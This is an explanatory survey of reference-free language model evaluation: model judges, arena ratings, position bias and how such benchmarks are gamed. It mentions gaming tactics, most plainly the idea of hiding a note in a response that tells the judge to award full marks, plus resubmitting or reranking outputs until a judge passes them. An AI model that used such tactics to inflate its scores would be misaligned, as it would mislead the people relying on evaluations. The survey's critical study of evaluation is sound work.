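# Reference-free evaluation of language models and how its benchmarks are gamed

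## Scoring text with and without a reference answer

Reference-free evaluation means scoring a text from the text itself and the request it answers, without comparing it to an answer already known to be good. Researchers and developers use it to measure how well language models write, explain and give advice, tasks which usually have no correct answer on file. A human voter or a second language model can do the scoring. The scores fill public rankings and serve as training signals, so developers have strong reasons to raise them, and some ways of doing so don't improve the text. *Gaming* here means raising a benchmark score, intentionally or not, without raising the quality it should measure.

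The older approach compares the output with a *reference answer*, a text or value that people have accepted in advance as correct or good. Where each question in a benchmark has one checkable answer, the fixed set of reference answers is the benchmark's *answer key*. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, write the difference as two functions. A reference-based measure M(x, ŷ, y\*) takes the request x, the output ŷ and the reference y\*. A reference-free measure M(x, ŷ) takes only the request and the output, so the scorer has to supply whatever y\* would have contributed. The request can include long source material, such as an article to be summarized, which doesn't count as a reference answer.

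### An arithmetic question, a translation and a story

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes this test question: if f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, what is f(2)? The answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. With an answer key, a short program can extract the final number from the model's output and check it against 0. This takes little compute, and the result is hard to dispute unless the question has leaked into the model's training data (contamination). Scoring by similarity to a reference text works badly here, since "The answer is 7" shares three of its four words with "The answer is 0".

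The remaining option is a *judge*, which is whatever grades an output, most often a language model with a prompt telling it how to grade. Without a reference, a judge has to solve the problem itself or go by how sound the reasoning looks. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it two models' answers in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. That count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. On at least one of these questions, GPT-4 could find the right answer when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Judges have improved a lot since 2023 and would not fail on this polynomial, but every judge still has some questions at the limit of what it can check.

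The translation example is a German sentence from Deutsch and colleagues: "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater." *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". The human reference reads "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover." Accepting only this exact wording would reject almost every good translation, so researchers measure overlap instead. BLEU, the standard measure for translation since 2002, scores an output higher the more runs of words it shares with one or more human translations. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 as the counterpart for summaries, counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that an output shares with human-written summaries.

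The incorrect output "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat" shares seven of its eleven words with the reference, including the opening run of four. The correct output "He isn't sick, though; he's just badly hung over" shares one of its nine. BLEU and ROUGE use more elaborate calculations than this count, and over thousands of sentences such accidents partly cancel out. But their scores still rise with shared wording, which is only loosely related to shared meaning.

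Scoring without a reference can still rate the "cat" mistranslation higher than the correct "hangover". Deutsch and colleagues scored the cat sentence and the human reference with Prism-src, an automatic measure based on the probability a translation model assigns to an output given the source. The cat sentence scored −0.4 and the human reference −1.6, where closer to zero is better. They had deliberately searched for the output that Prism-src would rate highest, so this stress test provides little evidence about typical outputs.

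Suppose, finally, that the request is for a 300-word story about a stolen bicycle. No answer key can exist. Someone could write a sample story and measure overlap with it, but the result would mostly reflect incidental details the two stories shared, such as a padlock. A judge is needed instead. The judge can give the story a mark out of ten, perhaps using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Or it can make a *pairwise comparison*, deciding which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Often the second output comes from a fixed rival model and is called a *baseline response*. It isn't a reference answer, because nobody assumes it is correct or even good. A model's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win, so 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses give a win rate of 60%.

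Where a question does have a right answer, two numbers describe how well a judge finds it. The *true-positive rate* T is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Both are needed, since a judge that passes everything has a perfect T. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, the judge will report a score of

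a·T + (1 − a)·F.

With a = 0.5, T = 0.95 and F = 0.40, the model scores 67.5%. If its wrong answers become more persuasive and F rises to 0.60, the score rises to 77.5%, even though the model is still right half the time.

Removing the reference tends to raise F. The survey of earlier work in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference give wrong answers too much credit. *SAGE* (2025) explains that, on matters of fact, such a judge can rely only on what it learned in training. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tested how well voice assistants call software tools, all three models scored higher when the judge saw no reference. The models' ranking stayed the same, though, and some of the gap may come from judges with a reference penalizing harmless deviations from it.

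### Why references gave way to judges

Cost is one reason to score text without references. People have to write and check every reference. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out that many tasks need several per item because the same content can take many equally good forms. For dialogue and stories, collecting enough references is nearly impossible. The same survey warns that reference-free evaluation also costs money, since many of its methods learn from paid human ratings.

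Overlap measures also became less useful as the texts improved. BLEU and ROUGE often fail to capture whether a text is factually consistent, is well organised and follows the instruction, so *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) and similar work use written criteria. Even for short factual answers, exact matching rejects many correct replies, and a reference list can omit a valid answer.

Scoring text without a reference answer began in machine translation. A company that translates its support pages by machine needs to find the bad sentences but has no human translation to compare them with. An early paper, *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004), treated this as predicting how far to trust an output, a task later called quality estimation. *Sentence-level MT evaluation without reference translations* (Gamon, Aue and Smets, 2005) combined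 two signals: how predictable a French sentence was under a language model, and a classifier's score for how closely it resembled human writing. The combined score had a correlation of 0.42 with human quality ratings, compared with 0.58 for BLEU, which uses a human reference translation. *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009) fitted a regression on up to 84 features, including the ratio of source length to output length. The first shared competition followed in 2012, according to Machine Translate's *Quality estimation*.

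Large language models made the hand-built features unnecessary. According to the short history in *Who can we trust?* (2026), early methods of this kind used the probability a model gave to a text, while later ones prompt the model for a score or a critique. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate translations from 0 to 100, using the same prompt with and without the line containing the human reference. GPT-4's averaged scores put pairs of translation systems in the same order as professional raters 89.8% of the time with the reference and 87.6% without it, compared with 70.8% for BLEU. The reference therefore raised agreement by about two percentage points. The same year, Zheng and colleagues applied the method to chat assistants and found that GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of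 the time, about as often as two humans agree.

### Cases near the line

In reference-based evaluation, a judge receives a reference answer along with the output. Its verdict should depend on whether the output agrees with that fixed answer, as in string matching, but the judge can also recognise paraphrases. How much the reference helps varies a good deal. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of model-written text, a judge with a high-quality reference put two texts in the same order as human raters 92% of the time on end-to-end writing tasks. Without one, it agreed with them 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found nearly the opposite for news summaries. Giving the judge the source article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help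 on single-answer questions. One plausible explanation is that a faithful summary can include different facts from the reference, and the judge then treats those differences as errors.

A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped correct references for wrong ones and told the judges to grade against whatever reference they were given. Half the candidate answers matched that reference and half did not. Randomly swapping the references on science questions cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level, because it kept grading from its own knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An evaluation that gives an older judge a reference can therefore still be partly reference-free.

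Expert rubrics are harder to classify as reference-based or reference-free. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric from physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each rubric item as a criterion with a number of points, which is negative for things a response should avoid. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a version for training in which rubrics average 11.4 criteria, GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks are weighted by points to give a score. This scoring is reference-free, because there is no model response to compare with and a model still decides whether free text satisfies each criterion. But the classification matters less here than the content of the criteria. "Communicates clearly" leaves the judge as much discretion as it would have without a rubric,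 whereas "Tells the user to call an ambulance" gives it part of the correct answer.

Unit tests for code do use reference answers. Each test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value that somebody fixed in advance. The tests don't require a reference program, and two solutions with no lines in common can both pass. Zheng and colleagues accordingly group HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the benchmarks that software can validate automatically. The result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but a program that handles only the tested inputs will also pass.

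### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest people available would not make the best team.

Benchmarks suffer from this in two ways that are worth keeping apart. One is deliberate. Someone with aims of their own acts on the measure, for instance by hiding a note in a response that tells the judge to award full marks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the adversarial form. The other is drift, and selection by score produces it with no bad intent anywhere. In their simplest model the score M is true quality G plus random error. Whoever keeps the highest-scoring outputs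 keeps those with high quality and also those with lucky errors. If quality and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the error averages zero, then the expected quality of an output with score m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²),

where μ is average quality and σ_G² and σ_E² are the variances of quality and error. With equal variances, half of any lead in the score is real. If the candidates are all equally good, σ_G² is zero and none of it is. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and publishes the best score among them has told no lie, and the number is still too high.

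In that model, selecting by score still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough (formally, when the error has a thicker power-law tail than quality does), higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality.

Judges' errors are often systematic. Long answers may tend to be better because writers who know more have more to say. A scorer that learns from such examples can treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this case. It can happen without anyone noticing the pattern. If a developer does notice and starts training for length because longer answers score higher, that is closer to cheating, though the benchmark score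 looks the same in both cases.

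## How model-graded and pairwise benchmarks are built

Anyone who builds a reference-free benchmark has to pick prompts, collect outputs from each model, decide what to compare those outputs with, write the judge's instructions, collect its verdicts, turn the verdicts into a score and check that score against human opinion. These steps differ considerably across five well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Output compared with | Judge | Score |
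|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions | Usually nothing | GPT-4 | Mean mark from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (2024) | 805 instructions | Stored outputs of GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard (2024) | 500 hard user questions | Stored outputs of an early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena (since 2023) | Whatever users type | Another unnamed model | The users | Bradley–Terry rating |
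| HealthBench (2025) | 5,000 medical conversations | A rubric by physicians | GPT-4.1 | Share of available points |

The first three are now mostly obsolete because their judges and baselines are versions of GPT-4 that current models surpassed long ago. Arena, called Chatbot Arena until recently, is still running in late 2026, and researchers have still been using HealthBench this year.

Some recent tests give models tasks from a real workplace. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results for six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities.

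### Prompts, outputs and opponents

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten MT-Bench questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, coding and maths, and gave each question a follow-up. The questions are public, so developers can practise on them. Arena-Hard uses questions that people typed into Chatbot Arena. These were grouped by topic and rated by a language model for how demanding they were, and the benchmark includes two from each of 250 topics. Hard questions are better for comparing strong models, which all answer easy ones well.

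Arena has no fixed set of questions, so nobody can memorise them in advance. A user types a prompt, reads the outputs of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or for a tie. The site then reveals the names. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, object that the questions vary widely in quality, that most voters can't be assumed to be experts in what they ask about, and that outsiders can't check the ranking because its core data aren't public.

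The builders then run every model on the prompts, often only once per prompt. Length limits and the amount of reasoning a model may do affect its outputs, so two scores are comparable only if these settings match.

A pairwise benchmark also needs responses to compare against. Using a fixed baseline response for each prompt limits the number of comparisons, since adding a model to AlpacaEval takes 805 however many models are already on the list. But the baseline becomes less useful as models improve. AlpacaEval's first version used outputs from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. GPT-4 beat them about 95% of the time, which left little room for better models to score higher, so the second version switched to outputs from GPT-4 Turbo.

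Staleness is part of a more general problem, which Son, Oh and colleagues (2024) describe in *VARCO Arena*. Comparing two models' outputs through a baseline helps only when the baseline falls between them in quality. A perfect judge records two wins if both outputs are better than the baseline and two losses if both are worse, so the builders can't tell which output was better.

### Instructions and rubrics

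Under the MT-Bench prompt, the judge must be impartial, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then give a score from 1 to 10. Two judges could reasonably weigh those six qualities very differently. Scores also bunch near the top. GPT-4 scored 8.99 in 2023, which left about one point for all later improvement.

A pairwise judge compares two outputs, so it doesn't need to apply a numerical scale consistently. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the judge's probability that each output is better, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. In Arena-Hard, the judge first answers the question itself, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "much better" to "much worse".

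On HealthBench, the judge marks each of the physicians' criteria as met or unmet, and the score is the total points of the criteria met divided by the total positive points. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, plus one worth −6 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that meets the first and third criteria but also recommends the dangerous dose gets (7 + 3 − 6) / 15, or 27%. The physicians set the penalty for the dose when they wrote the rubric, so the judge only has to determine whether the response recommends it.

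### The Bradley–Terry model

A win rate against one baseline is easy to read. On Arena, however, models meet different opponents, and winning 60% of votes against strong rivals is a better result than winning 60% against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this. It gives each model i one rating R_i and assumes that

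P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1/1.562 ≈ 0.64. The predicted rate is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, again counting each tie as half a win. If model A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, B wins 60 of 100 with C, and C's rating is fixed at 1000, then B's rating is about 1070 and A's is about 1170. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 73% of the time, even though the two were never compared. The Elo system in chess uses the same formula and adjusts ratings after every game. Arena began with Elo updates and later switched to fitting all the votes together,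 because the order of the votes shouldn't matter when the models don't change.

Estimating these ratings precisely takes many votes. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 55% to 73%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 30 to 175 points. A 5-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.7%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes roughly 18,500 direct votes.

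The rating model also assumes that votes are independent and that quality is a single number that applies to every prompt. These assumptions can fail however many votes there are. Suppose A wins 80% of coding comparisons with B and loses 80% of writing comparisons. If 60% of users ask about code and the rest about writing, A wins 56% overall and leads by 42 rating points. If 40% ask about code, A trails by 42 points, even though neither model has changed.

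With three models, a single rating for each can completely hide how they differ by category. Suppose the rankings are A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on writing and C > A > B on maths, with equal numbers of each kind of question. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Arena publishes separate rankings by category, which help with this.

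### Tournaments and leagues

Strong models get similar scores when each is compared only with a fixed baseline. If A beats an old baseline in 97% of comparisons and B beats it in 95%, the two look nearly equal, yet the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A would beat B 63% of the time. Comparing every pair of models directly would show this difference, but 20 models would require 190 comparisons per prompt.

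Son and colleagues propose a knockout tournament instead. For each prompt, they place the models in a new random bracket, and the judge decides each match until one output is left. With n models this takes n − 1 comparisons, one fewer than a fixed baseline needs. A single tournament identifies only a winner, so they pool the matches from all the prompts and fit ratings to them. By their formula, any two of 20 models meet at least 13 times over 500 prompts. Strong models play more matches because they stay in longer. Pooling assumes that results don't depend on the prompt, the same assumption that fails in the coding and writing example.

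The tournament method saves a few comparisons and usually matches Chatbot Arena's ranking slightly better than a fixed baseline does. The test used the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and 20 leading models, with Chatbot Arena's ranking taken as the truth. The match was measured with Spearman correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical. With GPT-4o as the judge, the tournament reached 0.970 and the fixed baseline 0.964. With 250 prompts, the baseline was slightly ahead, 0.963 to 0.960. The tournament's lead was larger with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.811 against 0.756, but with two very small judges it did worse than the baseline.

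Adding a new model to an existing ranking is also awkward. The researchers tried a series of matches that narrowed down the model's position, as in a binary search. With GPT-4o as the judge, this placed models an average of 1.72 places from their true position. Comparing the new model only with the top model's outputs reduced the error to 1.39 places, so they recommend a fixed baseline for this purpose.

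*League of LLMs* also does without fixed prompts. Eight models take turns writing a hard question, the other seven answer it, and every model grades all the answers except its own. In maths, each judge ranks the answers, and higher ranks earn more points. In programming, each judge gives marks out of 100 for correctness, efficiency, readability and modularity. One full run costs about $2 for maths and $3 for programming.

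The question's author also gives the judges an answer to use, so the league isn't strictly reference-free. When Guo and colleagues removed that answer from the judges' prompt, the final rankings stayed largely the same. The programming ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, which checks code by running it, and the maths ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with MATH500, which has an answer key. These results are encouraging but come from only eight models. The league's rankings were also only moderately stable. A measure of whether the same models reach the top four was 70.7%, compared with an average overlap of 50% between two groups of four picked at random from eight.

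New questions make memorised answers less useful. In 22 of 280 maths responses (7.9%), the model treated the question as a familiar one and applied the standard solution, which didn't fit. But the programming format may be open to gaming. No model answers its own question, so a model could lower its rivals' average marks without affecting its own by setting an extremely hard one. Ranking the answers, as in maths, prevents this because the judges give the same total number of points however hard the question is.

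### Position bias and unstable verdicts

Judges often favour an output because of where it appears, a tendency called position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases. In *TASTE*, a benchmark of research judgement (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), swapping the order of two proposals still moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

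The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two outputs in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same output both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Baig and colleagues averaged the two results. If a judge prefers an output with probability 75% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and neither output gains an advantage from its position.

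Swapping the order of the outputs doesn't restore information that the judge never used. If a judge always picks the first output, every model scores exactly 50% after averaging over both orders, which is fair but doesn't show which model is better. Consistent with this, Baig and colleagues found that judge models with larger order effects tended to agree less with human experts, even after averaging.

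When a benchmark tests the judge itself, the position of the correct answer also matters. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired good and bad examples of design, branding and books, and had experts decide which was which. Their pairs had a position skew of 0.916, so a model could score very well by always choosing the same side. Randomising the sides brought the skew to about 0.5.

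A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. Small numerical differences between runs can still change a close decision. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check code that models had converted from one database system to another. At temperature 0, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

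If each item were judged twice, and verdicts on borderline items were coin flips while the rest never changed, that rate would mean about a third of the items were borderline. Much of this noise cancels out in an average over hundreds of items, but it matters more when someone resubmits one output until it passes. Repeating every verdict and taking the majority would help, but judging is already expensive. In the same project, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

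### Agreement on single items

The simplest way to check a judge is to measure how often it agrees with a person. GPT-4's reported agreement of more than 80% on MT-Bench excludes ties. Without ties, GPT-4 matched a human vote 85% of the time, and two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these rates fell to 66% and 63%. Random guessing among the three verdicts would give 33%.

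A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other without necessarily being better than an expert. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 89% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of cases, while a judge that was always right would agree with a person in 89%. Human agreement is therefore a useful yardstick, but it isn't the highest score a judge can get.

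Raw agreement can also make a judge look adequate when it is less reliable than the experts it replaces, because graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that on PHMForge, a test of AI agents for industrial maintenance, the model judge reached an alpha of 0.61, while human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82 among themselves. The sample was only 30 scenarios, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

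### Agreement on rankings

Benchmark builders more often report how well their whole ranking matches Arena's, and these figures are much higher. AlpacaEval's developers reported a correlation of 0.98 after adjusting for length, and the tournament figure above was 0.97. A judge that is often wrong about single outputs can still produce a ranking this close to Arena's, because random errors cancel out over many outputs.

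Say that people prefer model A's output to B's on a share w of prompts, and that the judge gives the same verdict as people with probability c, whichever model they prefer. The judge will then report a win rate for A of

w·c + (1 − w)(1 − c).

With w = 0.60 and c = 0.70, the judge prefers A on 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 of prompts. The judge is wrong on 30% of prompts, which shrinks A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 4. Over 500 prompts, it will still put the two models in the right order about 96% of the time. Models further apart in quality are easier to order, so almost any reasonable judge will produce a high correlation on a list that runs from very weak to very strong models.

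This works only if the errors don't favour one model. If the judge in the example were biased towards B's style, it might agree with people on 60% of the prompts where they prefer A and 80% of those where they prefer B. Its overall agreement would be 68%, almost the same as before, but A's win rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, which reverses the order. Adding prompts would only make the wrong order look more certain. Nearly every form of gaming depends on errors that favour one model.

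*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how a GPT judge and a Llama judge labelled the safety of responses from 16 small language models. The judges gave the same label to 75% of items on one benchmark and 81% on another, but their disagreements on the rest made the model rankings highly unstable.

These correlations are also imprecise when they cover few systems. In a competition for AI agents that Patel and colleagues describe, the correlation between public and hidden rankings of 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. Even a high correlation with Arena shows only that a judge reproduces the preferences of Arena's voters. If those voters reward something other than quality, a judge that rewards the same thing will appear well validated.

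### TASTE: judging research proposals

A model judge is hardest to check where experts disagree. TASTE tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

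Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After it, judgements that researchers were strongly confident in matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. The final benchmark, TASTE, keeps only confident judgements that put the two proposals at least two points apart. This leaves 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The filtering makes the labels cleaner but limits TASTE to the easier cases.

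The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models' accuracy was in the range expected from guessing. The models erred partly because, against the rubric's instructions, they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

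Fable 5's 60% may partly reflect luck. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. *TASTE* tested 19 models, and the best of 19 guessers would be expected to reach about 60%. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning and was 58% when it marked proposals one at a time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the human raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, so neither gave a considered opinion.

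Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, and that the lowest score of any model was about 41%. With so few pairs, a score somewhat under 50% is weak evidence that a model prefers the worse proposals.

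## Why a score without a reference favours text like the scorer's own

A judge's random errors mostly cancel out over many outputs, but a steady preference for one kind of text doesn't. Deutsch and colleagues argue that scoring without a reference almost inevitably creates such a preference, because a program that scores text has the same mathematical form as a program that writes it.

### Scorers as text generators

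A translation model, or any other text generator, has two parts. The first is a function that gives each possible output y a number for the input x, usually a probability:

θ(x, y) → a number.

The second is a search for the output with the highest number:

f_θ(x) = argmax_y θ(x, y),

where argmax_y means "the y that makes this largest". The search is approximate in practice. Beam search, for example, builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings.

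A reference-free metric M(x, ŷ) takes the same two inputs and also returns one number. It can therefore take the place of θ in the search:

g_M(x) = argmax_y M(x, y).

A reference-free score defines a generator that returns the highest-scoring output for each input. Running this generator exactly would usually take far too much computation, but the highest-scoring output still exists.

A reference-based metric M(x, ŷ, y\*) needs the reference y\*, which the system under test doesn't have, so the system can't run this search. It can only estimate the reference, for instance by producing many translations and choosing the one most like the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. This protection depends on keeping the references hidden, because anyone who has seen those for a fixed test set can get a top score by copying them.

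Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers can raise a reference-free score at test time by searching for outputs that M rates highly, without training a better model. They also conclude that systems that write like g_M will score well whether or not they are good, and that human text will often score below machine text, even when the human text is better.

The *Kater* sentence shows how this happens. Prism-src's score is an average log-probability under its translation model. If the logarithms are natural, the "cat" translation's −0.4 means a typical probability of 67% per word or word piece, and the human "hangover" translation's −1.6 means 20%. The model's own translation mentions a cat, so a translation that mentions one scores well. Idioms can produce a larger gap. For a sentence containing "Mit Mann und Maus" ("with all means available"), the human translation "And threw everything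 they had into our defense" scored −4.8, while the literal "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz" scored −0.4.

### What the equivalence leaves open

The formulas alone don't prove all of this. If a scorer always gave the mark that an ideal panel of translators would agree on, it would still be a function of x and ŷ with a best-scoring output, and searching for that output would produce excellent translations. The equivalence shows that there is a best-scoring output to search for, but the harm from searching for it depends on the metric's errors.

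The second conclusion also assumes that outputs similar to the best-scoring one get similar scores. This does not always hold, since a good metric would rate "he is ill" and "he is not ill" very differently even though they differ by one word. The assumption is plausible for Prism-src, which scores text by how likely its own model is to generate it. It is less obvious for a metric that was trained to predict human ratings and does not generate translations.

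### The experiments on translation and summaries

Deutsch and colleagues tested Prism-src, COMET-QE and QuestEval. COMET-QE, trained on past human ratings, turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers and predicts the rating a person would give. QuestEval, which scores summaries, generates questions from the article and the summary and checks how many can be answered correctly from the other text. It gives more weight to questions that can probably be answered from human-written summaries.

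The translations came from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, which had 10 to 20 systems for each of 18 language pairs. The summaries came from SummEval, which has 16 models, and REALSumm, which has 25. Both collections are based on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

The researchers searched for high-scoring outputs in three ways:

- For Prism-src, they ran beam search on the metric's own translation model.
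- For QuestEval, they built a summary out of the article's sentences, each time adding the one that raised the score most.
- For any of the metrics, they could take a list of good candidates from an existing model and keep the one with the highest score, which is called reranking.

All three methods beat every competing system on the metric they targeted. For German to English, reranking reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, 38% higher than the best competition entry's 0.347, with no new training. The same outputs often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics. The translations that maximised Prism-src scored only average on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares an output with a reference. The summaries that maximised QuestEval had among the lowest ROUGE scores in REALSumm.

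Human text also scored poorly. Only one German–English system had a lower Prism-src score than the human references, and nearly all the summarization models outscored the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, probably because its training data included people's ratings of human translations, whereas Prism-src and QuestEval depend on models trained on the same kinds of data as the systems they score. The bias against human text therefore comes partly from training, not only from the missing reference. But even with COMET-QE's training on human ratings, reranking still pushed COMET-QE scores far above those of every competition entry.

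To test whether the metrics favour similar systems, the researchers treated each metric's highest-scoring outputs as references (*pseudo-references*) and measured how closely every system's outputs resembled them. With the best-fitting similarity measure for each metric, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the Prism-src score, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. With BLEU as the measure, the correlations were 0.85 for Prism-src and 0.88 for COMET-QE.

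These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they look. A perfect metric's pseudo-references would be excellent translations, and good systems would resemble them, so the correlation would be high even without bias. Better evidence would be a system that the metric ranks higher than people do *because* it resembles the pseudo-references. Agrawal, Foster and colleagues had already looked for this in Prism-src in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021) and didn't find it. They called the approach "surprisingly robust", and a larger version matched BLEU. According to Ito and colleagues, these results also suggest that a translation model can correctly rank systems that translate better than it does, but Deutsch and colleagues' argument makes this doubtful.

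Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did not damage those rankings. Both findings can be right, because the 2019 competition entries are older than Prism-src and so nobody had tuned them to it. A metric can rank such systems well but fail once developers tune their systems to it.

### Tests with human raters

The largest gap in the 2022 experiments is that no person rated the optimised outputs. Deutsch and colleagues wanted human ratings but found them too expensive, so they used one set of automatic metrics to judge another.

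In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human raters to compare translations selected by a metric with greedy output, in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of each text and used a metric to select one. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

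Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy output, and the results were sometimes significantly worse. Selection with the reference-free metric MetricX-QE lowered that metric's own error estimate from 1.16 to 0.35 on a 25-point scale. Several other learned metrics also scored the selected translations above greedy output, but human raters disagreed, and for English to Malayalam they found the selected translations significantly worse. The raters also checked translations selected with a second reference-free metric, CometKiwi, on four kinds of English–German text and three kinds of Chinese–English text. They found more errors than in greedy output in all seven cases, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance.

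This is good evidence that optimising a reference-free metric can raise the score without raising quality, and that checking with a related metric may not reveal the problem. Accuracy usually suffered, while fluency often improved. But the study used one translation model and one rater per translation, and earlier studies with weaker models found real gains from this kind of selection. Kovacs and colleagues suggest those gains came mostly from fluency, which newer models already have. Choosing translations by their average rank across many metrics did beat greedy output, probably because the metrics make different mistakes.

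The ratings also weaken the complaint that metrics are biased against human text. In all six language pairs, raters found fewer errors in the greedy machine output than in the professional reference translations. Scoring a human translation below a machine one is a bias only if the human translation is better, and we can no longer safely assume that it is.

### Judges that follow instructions

A language model prompted to grade outputs is also a function of the request and the output, as long as the prompt stays the same, so the first conclusion applies to it too. A developer who can query the judge, or a similar one, can generate fifty answers and submit the one that scores highest. The same is true of a pairwise test with a fixed baseline response. If the opponents are unknown, there may be no best output, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

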